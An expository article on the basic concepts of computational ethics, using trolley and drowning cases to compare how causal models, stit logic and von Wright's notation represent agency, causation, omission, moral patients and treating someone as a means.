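# The basic concepts of a computational ethics: agency, omission, harm, intention and treating someone as a means

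## What a formal account of moral reasoning has to represent

Computational ethics studies moral judgements and principles in a form exact enough for a computer to run. Much of the work concerns small invented cases, and the best known come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it would kill one worker. In Footbridge, the bystander can push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The man would die, and his body would stop the trolley before it reached the five.

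In both cases, five people die if the bystander does nothing and one dies if the bystander acts. A program given only those numbers would have to return the same verdict for both, but people judge the cases differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put the cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge, and support was higher for Switch in every country. The visitors were volunteers, about a third of them young, college-educated men, so the percentages are a poor guide to whole populations. The direction of the difference is more reliable, since smaller surveys had already found it in at least 30 countries.

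Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point to two differences between the cases. The large man's death saves the five, while the lone worker's death in Switch saves nobody. Footbridge also requires the bystander to use personal force on the victim. Neither fact appears in a list of outcomes. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts by total welfare alone, may reply that the respondents are wrong to distinguish the cases. But the description can still include both facts, because a utilitarian program can ignore them and a program that distinguishes the cases needs them. Supervenience is the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. Anyone who accepts it and thinks these cases differ morally must identify the fact that makes the difference.

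### The programme, and two senses of "descriptive"

In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) present the field as a research programme modelled on David Marr's work on vision, which treated seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another and tried to describe that process mathematically. They define computational ethics to include work that puts ethics into algorithmic terms and work that uses the result to engineer AI systems or to understand how people make moral judgments. Researchers formalise a principle, test it against intuitions about cases, and revise either the principle or the intuition when the two conflict.

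The principle "make as many matches as possible" does not fully determine who should receive donor kidneys, because several allocations can tie for the maximum and give the kidneys to different people. Designers could break ties by general health, but poorer patients tend to have more illnesses besides kidney failure, so this rule may push them down the list. The designers would then have to reconsider the principle.

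The word "descriptive" has two senses here. Descriptive ethics, as Awad, Levine and colleagues use the term, is the study of the moral beliefs, judgements and behaviour that actually exist, whereas normative ethics is the study of what really is right and wrong. A descriptive *concept*, such as pulling a lever, is one that can be applied without judging anything good, bad, right or wrong. A normative concept, such as wrongness, carries such a judgement. The trolley survey belongs to descriptive ethics, but its participants answered a question about what the bystander should do, and "should" is normative.

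*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) gives equations for a psychological theory that people see a wrong where they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. The model's last variable is *perceived* wrongness, so the equations could predict every human judgement correctly and still leave open whether any of those judgements was right.

### Facts, derived concepts and verdicts

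A formal treatment of Switch has to keep three layers apart:

- Plain facts: who was where, what the bystander did, where the trolley went, who died, what the bystander wanted and expected.
- Derived concepts: whether the bystander did harm to the lone worker, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the bystander used him.
- Verdicts: whether pulling the lever was permissible, required or wrong.

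*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) presents a program for checking whether an action satisfies Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The user enters the possible actions, their consequences, the agent's goals, the people concerned, and a table of which events affect whom, marked plus or minus. The program first determines whether the action treats anyone as a means, then uses that result to determine whether the action satisfies the rule.

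The middle step, deciding whether someone is treated as a means, has two versions. In the first, a person is treated as a means if something that affects them also helps bring about the agent's goal. By this definition, the bystander in Switch does not treat the lone worker as a means, and pulling the lever is permissible. In the second, it is enough that a direct consequence of the action affects the person. The bystander then does treat the worker as a means, and since none of the bystander's goals benefits the worker, pulling the lever is impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice between the definitions to the modeller.

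This is why the middle layer is disputed, since most of the moral argument can be hidden in a definition. Ordinary words add to the problem. "Using someone" is usually a complaint, so it resembles what philosophers call a thick concept, of which cruelty is the standard example. Applying a thick concept seems "somehow to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Whether the evaluation is inherent in such concepts is an open question in that literature. If it is, a calculation from plain facts alone will not determine when they apply, but it might if the evaluation merely tends to accompany the word.

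A modeller can also settle a moral question by accident while writing down the facts. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) criticise two common shortcuts. Some programs list the worker's death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which treats pulling it as equivalent to shooting him. Others compare the world before and after, and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the workers before the trolley turns, this comparison attributes that death to the bystander too. Sarmiento and colleagues would have the lever directly affect only the trolley's movement, and have the program trace what follows. The plus and minus signs in Lindner and Bentzen's table raise a related worry, because somebody has to decide that an event is bad for a person before the program starts.

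### Switch as a causal model

Tracing what follows is the job of a causal model, a set of variables with equations that fix how each one's value depends on the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, model Switch with three variables. Let *A* be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if not. Let *Five* be 1 if the five workers die, and *One* be 1 if the lone worker dies. Then:

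*Five* = 1 − *A*

*One* = *A*

The model does not explain why the bystander pulls. A background variable, "exogenous" in the jargon, supplies the value of *A*.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) likens the equals sign in these equations to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side fixes the left and never the reverse. This differs from algebra when an intervention sets a variable directly, overriding its equation. Suppose the bystander has pulled the lever, so that *A* = 1, *One* = 1 and *Five* = 0. If an intervention then sets *One* to 0, as if the worker had survived, the equation for *One* drops out and the rest of the model stays as it was, so *A* is still 1 and the five are still alive. If the equations were read as algebra, *One* = 0 would force *A* = 0, meaning that the bystander had not pulled the lever.

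The same device gives the but-for test familiar from law. In the actual case, *A* = 1 and *One* = 1. If we set *A* to 0, *One* becomes 0. The worker would not have died but for the pull, so the pull is a but-for cause of his death. If a bystander does nothing, then by the same test *A* = 0 is a but-for cause of the five deaths, so the equations do not distinguish killing from letting die.

Halpern and Pearl define causes using a model that already contains causal relations. They argue that this is not circular, because the model's equations hold general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, while the definition is used to find the cause of a single event, such as the fire on a particular day. They do not try to reduce causation to something non-causal. What counts as a cause also depends on the model, and the modeller chooses its variables. Halpern and Pearl consider this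 an advantage because it shifts disagreement to which model better represents the situation. In ethical applications, the modeller therefore has to supply the variables and equations, since the formalism does not compute them.

That input can grow without obvious limit. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of a compulsory vaccine, where the judgement changes if many people are allergic to it, and changes again if most of the allergic people share one ethnicity. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats the difficulty as one of limited resources, since a finite agent that considers more beings has less capacity left to work out how their interests interact.

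### The equations for Footbridge and Loop

Two variables for deaths are not enough to distinguish Switch from Footbridge, because the equations *Five* = 1 − *A* and *One* = *A* fit both cases. The model must also represent how the five survive. It can do this with two more variables, *Hit*, which is 1 if the trolley hits the one person, and *Stop*, which is 1 if that collision stops the trolley before it reaches the five.

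A third case, Loop, is useful for comparison. The bystander again pulls a lever, but the side track curves back to the main track ahead of the five, and only the body of the person on it stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give Loop separate variables for the collision, the death and the stopping of the trolley, with the collision causing the other two. Extending their equations to the lever and the five workers, and doing the same for Footbridge, gives this:

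| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1 means | bystander pulls lever | bystander pulls lever | bystander pushes man |
| *Hit* | = *A* | = *A* | = *A* |
| *One* | = *Hit* | = *Hit* | = *Hit* |
| *Stop* | not needed | = *Hit* | = *Hit* |
| *Five* | = 1 − *A* | = 1 − *Stop* | = 1 − *Stop* |
| Result if *A* = 0 | five die | five die | five die |
| Result if *A* = 1 | one dies | one dies | one dies |
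| Result if *A* = 1 and *Hit* set to 0 | nobody dies | five die | five die |

The last row is an intervention that shows a difference not visible in the outcomes. If the trolley misses the one person, everyone lives in Switch, but the five die in Loop and Footbridge.

Loop and Footbridge, however, have the same equations. They differ only in what *A* means, which no calculation on the equations uses. Yet in the study by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 72% of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in Loop, 21 points more than in Footbridge. The drop from Switch to Loop was only 9 points, even though the causal structure changes there. Endorsement in Loop was between the other two in every country. Personal force is one candidate for the fact missing from the equations, and a modeller who thinks it matters has to add a variable for it.

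The choice of variables can also change what an agent counts as intending within a single case. In the Loop trolley case, if a model uses one variable for both the collision and the death, so that the death itself stops the trolley, then the bystander intends to kill under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. If the model uses separate variables, the bystander intends only the collision.

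### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test is easy to apply to the trolley cases because each death has only one possible cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the standard counterexample to the test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, yet it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have shattered without it.

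Lindner and Bentzen, whose program uses the but-for test, concede that it fails when someone shoots a victim who is already about to die of poison. Either the shot or the poison would have killed the victim without the other, so neither passes the test.

Halpern's remedy needs variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. In the actual case, Billy's rock does not hit an intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not count, because removing it leaves Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, whatever actual facts we hold fixed.

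An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and, with some facts about the actual situation held fixed, a change in the event would have changed the outcome. A last condition excludes irrelevant parts, so that dropping a lit cigarette can be the cause of a fire but dropping it and sneezing cannot. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes a cause as a but-for cause conditional on something true. Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and 2005, also allowed counterfactual settings, such as Billy not throwing, and needed a further clause to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause.

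Not everyone accepts the remedy. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions and describes the Halpern-Pearl family as by far the most influential. Its main rival is the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Sarmiento and colleagues adopt this test and apply it to two factories that discharge waste into a lake at the same moment, where either discharge alone would leave a village without water. Their definition counts each discharge as a cause, whereas Halpern's 2015 definition, applied to a forest fire with the same structure, counts the lightning and the dropped match together as the cause and each as only a part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts, which reduces the difference between the two definitions. A program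 that assigns responsibility would still have to specify which of the two relations it looks for. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) continues to build on the 2015 definition.

### Other formal languages

Causal models are one of several ways to represent these concepts formally. Logics of action have sentences about agents and what they do. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), for example, writes *Does*(*a*, *b*) for "agent *a* does action *b*", treats an omission as the negation of that sentence, and allows either to be a cause. The event calculus describes which events start and end which states of affairs over time. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) adds operators for belief, desire and intention to it, to formalise the doctrine that harm can be permissible as a side effect where the same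 harm as a means is not. Logic programs consist of facts and rules from which a solver draws conclusions, and Sarmiento and colleagues translate their account of causation into one. These families overlap, since some event-calculus models run as logic programs. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) also covers systems that learn from examples of moral judgements and need not define any derived concept explicitly.

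A full description of a trolley case has to include both what would have happened otherwise and what the bystander had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that a leading logic of action and an event-calculus model of the trolley problem cannot express counterfactuals, and so will handle cases like Suzy and Billy poorly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that ordinary logic programs represent belief and intention badly and can become inconsistent when representing them.

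## Agents and patients

In the causal model of Switch, the variable *A* stands for the bystander's choice, but nothing in the equations marks it as a choice. A gust of wind that moved the lever would have the same effect on *One* and *Five*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mark the difference by declaring *A* an "action variable", whose values are the actions the agent can choose among. Lindner and Bentzen put the agent's options in a separate set and require exactly one of them to be true in any situation. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* has three built-in types, Object, Agent and Action, and the user declares that an individual, such as Karli, is an Agent. In each case the modeller decides who is an agent before any calculation starts.

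This causes few problems in the trolley cases, since everyone agrees that the bystander is an agent and the trolley is not. There is less agreement about whether thermostats, mice, companies and computer programs are agents.

### Seeing to it that

Stit logic takes its name from the phrase "sees to it that". Its basic sentence, [*a* stit: *Q*], means that agent *a* sees to it that *Q* is true. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed all doing as making something so or making it not so. Belnap proposes that a sentence describes something an agent did if it can be paraphrased as saying that the agent saw to it. "The bystander pulled the lever" passes this test because it amounts to "the bystander saw to it that the bystander pulled the lever", while "the bystander caught a cold" normally has no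 such paraphrase.

The logic represents time as a tree with one past and many possible futures. A *moment* is a point on the tree, and a *history* is one complete path through it. At each moment every agent has a *choice set*, which divides the histories passing through that moment into non-overlapping groups. The agent chooses one group, and other agents and chance determine which history within it comes about. A sleeping agent has a choice set with a single group containing all of these histories, and so has no real choice.

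There are several versions of the operator. Belnap's original version looks back to an earlier choice that guaranteed the present state of affairs. The *deliberative* version, which Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, studied at length, concerns the choice an agent is making now. On history *h* at moment *m*, agent *i* deliberatively sees to it that φ if and only if:

1. φ is true at *m* on every history in the group that *i* chooses on *h*.
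2. φ is false at *m* on at least one history that passes through *m*.

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, write the condition in symbols. Slightly adapted, it is:

*m*/*h* ⊨ [*i* dstit: φ] if and only if *m*/*h*′ ⊨ φ for all *h*′ in Choice(*i*, *m*, *h*), and *m*/*h*″ ⊨ ¬φ for some *h*″ in *H*(*m*)

Here *m*/*h* ⊨ φ means that φ is true at *m* on *h*, Choice(*i*, *m*, *h*) is the group that *i* chooses on *h*, and *H*(*m*) contains every history through *m*. The sentence φ is usually about the future.

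Suppose that the bystander in Switch can pull the lever or leave it alone, and that the lone worker has some chance of jumping clear. There are three histories. On *h*1 the bystander pulls and the worker dies. On *h*2 the bystander pulls and the worker jumps clear. On *h*3 the bystander leaves the lever alone and the five die. The choice set has two groups, {*h*1, *h*2} and {*h*3}. If *h*1 is what actually happens, the condition gives these results:

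| Sentence | *h*1 | *h*2 | *h*3 | Does the bystander see to it, on *h*1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five will survive | true | true | false | Yes |
| The lone worker will die | true | false | false | No: pulling left his survival open |
| The trolley is out of control | true | true | true | No: it could not have been false |

Although the pull is a but-for cause of the worker's death, the bystander did not see to it that the worker died, because stit requires the action to guarantee the outcome. If the worker had no chance of jumping clear, *h*2 would not be possible, and the bystander would have seen to it that he died. A program that assigned responsibility by stit alone would therefore excuse anyone whose victim had a slim chance of escape, including someone who spins the cylinder of a revolver and fires it at another person's head.

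The second clause keeps agents from getting credit for what was going to be true anyway. A simpler operator, the Chellas stit, omits this clause. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) point out in *Action theories* that, under the simpler operator, every agent sees to it that every logical truth holds. Both operators can express refraining.

Stit models also require agents' choices to be independent, meaning that any choice open to one agent can occur together with any choice open to another. Herzig and colleagues give the example of two people at a door too narrow for both. Both can choose to try to enter, but they cannot both succeed, so the requirement suits choices better than completed actions. Independence also implies that one agent can make another see to something only if that thing was already settled. The deliberative operator rules out even this case, because its second clause excludes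 whatever is settled. Under that operator, a gang leader who orders a killing therefore never sees to it that the hitman sees to the victim's death. The logics of "bringing it about that", a rival family, drop independence and can describe such cases, though their users disagree about whether the leader also brings about the death.

Stit logic defines what an agent does, given agents and choices that Belnap postulates. He deliberately leaves out intention. He sets aside computer science's logics of programs because they concern action in a sense wide enough to include starter motors. But stit's truth condition also allows a modeller to give a starter motor a choice set.

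### Testing for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to find the agents in a system by experiment. They propose that an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not block it for a reason, because the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider.

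Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

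and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, so that the probability for the right-hand square falls to 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a second one, its *mechanism*, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of the mouse's choice is its rule for choosing. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether others change in response. The choice is a decision if the rule for choosing responds to a change in another mechanism, but no longer does so when the choice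 has no effects.

A further intervention identifies the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer adapts to how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The procedure finds both the agent and its goal, whereas the user of Lindner and Bentzen's program has to enter them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose what best serves their goals, which limits how far the proof applies to people. Another assumption fails when two agents share a goal, so the procedure treats a person and a robot assistant with the same goal as a single agent.

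A thermostat alone fails the test for agency, because it would go on switching a heater as before even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same reasoning applies to many AI systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts while the finished system usually does not.

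Other tests measure agency by degree. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require an agent's actions to rest on beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from them, and to be explainable by them. They then score simulated agents in a maze by "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it expects to observe. An agent can score low because its surroundings leave it little to influence, so a prisoner in a bare cell might score below a mouse in a maze.

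### Dependence on a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a manufacturer builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but producing the thermometer becomes the goal.

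Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from four conditions that a common definition places on agents, and argue that each holds or fails only relative to a choice the observer makes:

- **A boundary.** When a person feels their way with a stick, the observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
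- **Being the source of one's actions.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the answer varies with the choice of variables.
- **Having a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of keeping it at 20°, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs some principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- **Adapting.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

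Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument shows that an observer needs some principle for picking out goals, but it does not establish their claim that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, yet scientists still have reasons to prefer some of them. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive and explanatory power as possible grounds for choosing a frame. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) raises the worry that agency might depend on the observer, and similarly asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent.

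Even if Abel and colleagues are right, agency can still be a fact relative to a frame. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and neither statement involves a value judgement. Similarly, once the variables are fixed, experiment can show whether the thermometer's designer would have drawn a different blueprint. Choosing the variables does not require a value judgement either. Agency therefore remains a descriptive concept, but a program cannot determine whether something is an agent until someone supplies a frame.

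The choice of what to include in a model can have moral consequences. If a faulty thermometer leads a nurse to give the wrong dose, a model without the thermometer's blueprint leaves out the designer, who may be the person most at fault. The choice matters less for the bystander in Switch, who is an agent in almost any model that includes the lever and the workers.

### Agency, moral agency and responsibility

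The mouse counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, but nobody thinks it does wrong by taking the cheese. A *moral agent* is an agent to whom moral requirements apply, so calling someone a moral agent implies that some actions are required of them or forbidden to them. Moral agency is therefore a normative concept, even if the capacities that qualify someone for it are descriptive.

List sets out capacities of this kind in his account of free will, which many philosophers consider a precondition of responsibility. The agent must act on beliefs and desires, it must have more than one possible course of action, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. Deliberative stit covers only the second condition. It can treat a sleepwalker correctly if the modeller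 provides a choice set with one group, but the modeller must already know that the sleepwalker had no choice.

*Responsibility* relates an agent to a particular outcome. A bystander who diverts a trolley into a tunnel, with no reason to suspect anyone is inside, is a moral agent but may not be responsible for a death there. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that a definition of moral responsibility must combine causation, blameworthiness and intention.

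People can easily read too much into tests for agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) divides agency into levels and notes that discussions of morality and free will usually assume level 4, whereas most tests based on outside observation start from level 1 and work up. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that a system can imitate an agent's behaviour without being one. Observers who rely on behaviour may wrongly treat such a system as a moral agent, as responsible, or as a being whose own treatment matters.

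### The list of patients

Early logics of action included a term for whoever was acted on. In 1962, as Belnap recounts, the logician Alan Ross Anderson wrote *M*(*x*, *p*, *y*) for "*x* does *p* to (or for) *y*". The stit operator has no term for *y*. A causal model can partly fill this gap by showing what an action changes, but it doesn't show which changes affect a patient, a being whose treatment matters morally. Pulling the lever changes both the wear on the track and what happens to the worker, and only the worker is a patient.

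Lindner and Bentzen have the user list the patients, whom they define as persons "who must be considered ethically". The word "must" already makes this definition normative. The user also supplies the pluses and minuses, so the program can calculate that the lone worker in Switch dies, but not that his death is bad for him. When they model a man who kills himself to escape pain, they give his suicide a plus and note that a minus would lead to the same verdict.

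Under the stricter of Lindner and Bentzen's two definitions of treating someone as a means, pulling the lever in Switch is impermissible. It becomes permissible if the user deletes the lone worker from the list of patients. The equations stay the same and he still dies, but the rule no longer applies to him.

A missing entry is also ambiguous. Lindner and Bentzen intend their models to represent what the agent considers possible, so the table records only effects that the agent knows about. Someone may be missing because the agent was unaware of them, which may excuse the agent, or because the modeller thinks they do not count, which is a moral position.

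Formalisms without such a list still need a way to determine who counts. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's models, a utility function represents the agent's preferences over complete outcomes, so what happens to a being the agent cares nothing about may not affect the utilities. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, a newborn baby or a dog would have to be either an Agent or an Object, and neither built-in type obviously fits.

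### Can a description settle who counts?

Two criteria of moral status are especially influential. The first is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer made this idea central to his case for animal liberation in the 1970s. The second is rational nature, the capacity to set ends and act on reasons. Kant held that rational beings are persons and ends in themselves, while beings without reason are things with only relative worth. Lindner and Bentzen adopt this criterion when they take Kant's rule to cover all rational beings affected by an action.

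The criteria give different results for the mouse, which can presumably suffer but cannot reflect on reasons. They also give different results for any being that could reason without feeling anything, and for newborn babies, unless the Kantian counts beings that will later become rational. Some Kantians reject Kant's conclusion about animals. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues on Kantian grounds that animals are ends in themselves.

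Sentience and rationality are both descriptive concepts. It may be very hard to find out whether a crab feels pain, but someone could do so without judging anything good or bad. But choosing whether all and only sentient beings count, or all and only rational ones, is a moral judgement. Two modellers could therefore agree on every fact about the mouse's nervous system and behaviour and still disagree about whether to list it.

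One reply appeals to supervenience, which implies that two beings alike in every descriptive respect, including their relations to others, have the same moral status. This rules out listing one of two such mice as a patient and omitting the other, but it does not determine which descriptive features matter. Another reply is that being a patient might be the same property as being sentient, just as water is H₂O. The patient list would then record a natural fact. But chemists discovered what water is by experiment, and it is hard to see what experiment would show that sentience matters rather than rationality. Anyone who proposes the identity has to defend it partly by moral argument, for instance by pointing out what a rationality criterion would permit people to do to babies.

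A modeller can at least keep the facts separate from the judgement about who counts as a patient. The description can list everyone and everything the action affects, and any facts that bear on their status, such as whether they feel pain or act on reasons, or will later be able to. A separate rule then selects the patients. The rule is still a normative input, but a reader who rejects it can replace it without describing the case again.

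## Acts and omissions

The causal model of Switch represents a bystander who leaves the lever alone only by the value *A* = 0. Some cases need more detail. Suppose a woman is drowning in a lake while a strong swimmer watches from the shore. A man beside the swimmer cannot swim. A shopkeeper in another city swims well but has never heard of the woman. None of the three saves her, but only the swimmer commits an omission, in the sense of not doing something that one could have done.

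### Negated actions

The simplest way to write an omission is to put "not" in front of an action, as *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* does when it negates the sentence *Does*(*a*, *b*). "The swimmer does not save the woman" is then true, but so is the same sentence about the man and the shopkeeper. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, deliberately uses "omission" this broadly. On her definition, an omission occurs when no event of a certain type occurs during a period that depends on the context. A program would need that period as an input, since a swimmer who goes in an hour too late does not save the woman.

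A causal model also represents what would have happened if a person had acted differently. Let *A* be 1 if a person goes into the water to help, and *Drown* be 1 if the woman drowns. For the swimmer, *Drown* = 1 − *A*. For the man who cannot swim, *Drown* = 1 whatever he does. The shopkeeper gets the same equation as the swimmer, because an intervention can give a variable a value that nobody could have brought about. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, count even "small miracles" as interventions, and if a miracle put the shopkeeper in the lake, he would save her.

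### Forbearance

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed a narrower notion, forbearance, in lectures at St Andrews in 1959 and 1960, the first half of which became *Norm and Action*. In the third chapter, online in the Gifford Archives as *Act and Ability*, he defines it this way: an agent forbears to do something on a given occasion if and only if the agent can do it and does not. The swimmer therefore forbears to save the woman, while the man and the shopkeeper do not.

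This is the weakest of several senses that von Wright distinguishes. It applies even to a swimmer who has her back turned and never notices the woman. In a stronger sense, agents forbear only what they know they can do. A still stronger sense requires that they also decide not to do it, and the strongest requires that they also feel tempted to do it.

For von Wright, agents "can" do something if they know how and would succeed on most occasions when they try. They also need an opportunity, which the shopkeeper lacks. In von Wright's example, a man beside a river too wide for him to swim cannot forbear to cross it, but he can forbear to try. Similarly, a weak swimmer who could never reach the woman may still forbear to try to save her.

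Von Wright chooses to count a failed attempt at something the agent is able to do as forbearing to do it. A strong swimmer who tries to save the woman and, for once, fails has then "forborne" to save her, just like one who stayed on the shore. Von Wright admits that "failing to do" might be closer to ordinary usage. A program that assigns blame would need to record separately whether the agent tried.

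Von Wright's notation also records what would happen without the agent. Let *p* mean that the woman is alive. He writes *p*T¬*p* for a change from *p* to not-*p*, *p*T*p* for *p* staying true, *d* for doing and *f* for forbearing. This gives four possibilities:

| What the agent does | Notation | Without the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues a drowning woman | *d*(*p*T*p*) | she dies | she lives |
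| Lets a drowning woman die | *f*(*p*T*p*) | she dies | she dies |
| Drowns a woman who was safe | *d*(*p*T¬*p*) | she lives | she dies |
| Leaves a safe woman alone | *f*(*p*T¬*p*) | she lives | she lives |

### Refraining in stit logic

Stit logic writes refraining by placing one operator inside another:

[*a* dstit: ¬[*a* dstit: *Q*]]

In words, agent *a* sees to it that *a* does not see to it that *Q*. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) uses the same construction for an agent who refrains from fulfilling a duty.

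Let *Q* mean that the woman survives. On history *h*1 the swimmer goes in and saves her. On *h*2 the swimmer stays on the shore and the woman drowns. On *h*3 the swimmer stays on the shore and a passing boat rescues the woman. The swimmer chooses between {*h*1} and {*h*2, *h*3}. On both *h*2 and *h*3 the swimmer does not see to it that *Q*, because staying on the shore does not guarantee that the woman survives. On *h*1 the swimmer does see to it that *Q*. Both clauses of the deliberative operator therefore hold on *h*2 and *h*3, so the swimmer refrains from saving the woman on both, even though the woman lives on *h*3.

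The inner formula alone would be too weak. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a student who can study or slack. Whichever she does, she does not see to it that it rains, but nobody would describe her as refraining from making it rain. An alternative formula, closer to von Wright, adds the missing ability:

¬[*a* dstit: *Q*] ∧ ◇[*a* dstit: *Q*]

The symbol ◇ means "on at least one history through this moment". The two formulas are equivalent because an agent sees to something either on every history in a chosen group or on none of them. So if the swimmer does not see to it on the actual history, her choice guarantees that she does not. By the ◇ clause, there is also a history on which she does. The equivalence does not hold in every logic of action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* treats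 the formulas as rival analyses. It also fails for the Chellas stit, under which the nested formula would count the student as refraining from causing rain.

The three representations give these results when the woman drowns:

| Case | "Does not save her" | Von Wright: forbears to save her? | Stit: refrains from saving her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer certain to succeed stays on shore | true | yes | yes |
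| Swimmer certain to succeed never notices her | true | yes, in the weakest sense | yes |
| Swimmer likely to succeed stays on shore | true | yes | no |
| Swimmer likely to succeed goes in but fails | true | yes | no |
| Man cannot swim | true | no | no |
| Shopkeeper is in another city | true | no | no |

The third and fourth rows differ because stit requires the agent's choice to guarantee the outcome. A swimmer with a small chance of failure cannot see to it that the woman survives, so the swimmer cannot refrain from seeing to it either, though she can refrain from going in.

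It is also hard to distinguish an omission from a killing in stit. If no boat could come, staying on the shore guarantees the woman's death, so the swimmer sees to it that she drowns. A murderer who could either hold a woman under or leave her alone has a choice with the same structure. Von Wright's notation separates the two cases because it records that the woman in the first case would die without intervention. This differs from the distinction between doing and allowing harm, since people can also allow harm by acting.

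All three representations are descriptive. They do not determine whether anyone ought to have saved the woman, although the modeller has to supply the agent's abilities or choices.

### The neighbour and the stranger

Von Wright saw no difference in principle between the consequences of acts and of forbearances. Many philosophers disagree. Some hold that only events can be causes and that an omission is not an event. Others require a physical connection between cause and effect, such as a transfer of energy, and someone who stands still on the shore transfers nothing to the drowning woman.

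In the standard example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather. Her neighbour has promised to water her flowers but does not, and the flowers die. A stranger two hours' drive away, who has never heard of the flowers, does not water them either. Most people would say that the neighbour's omission caused the flowers to die and that the stranger's did not.

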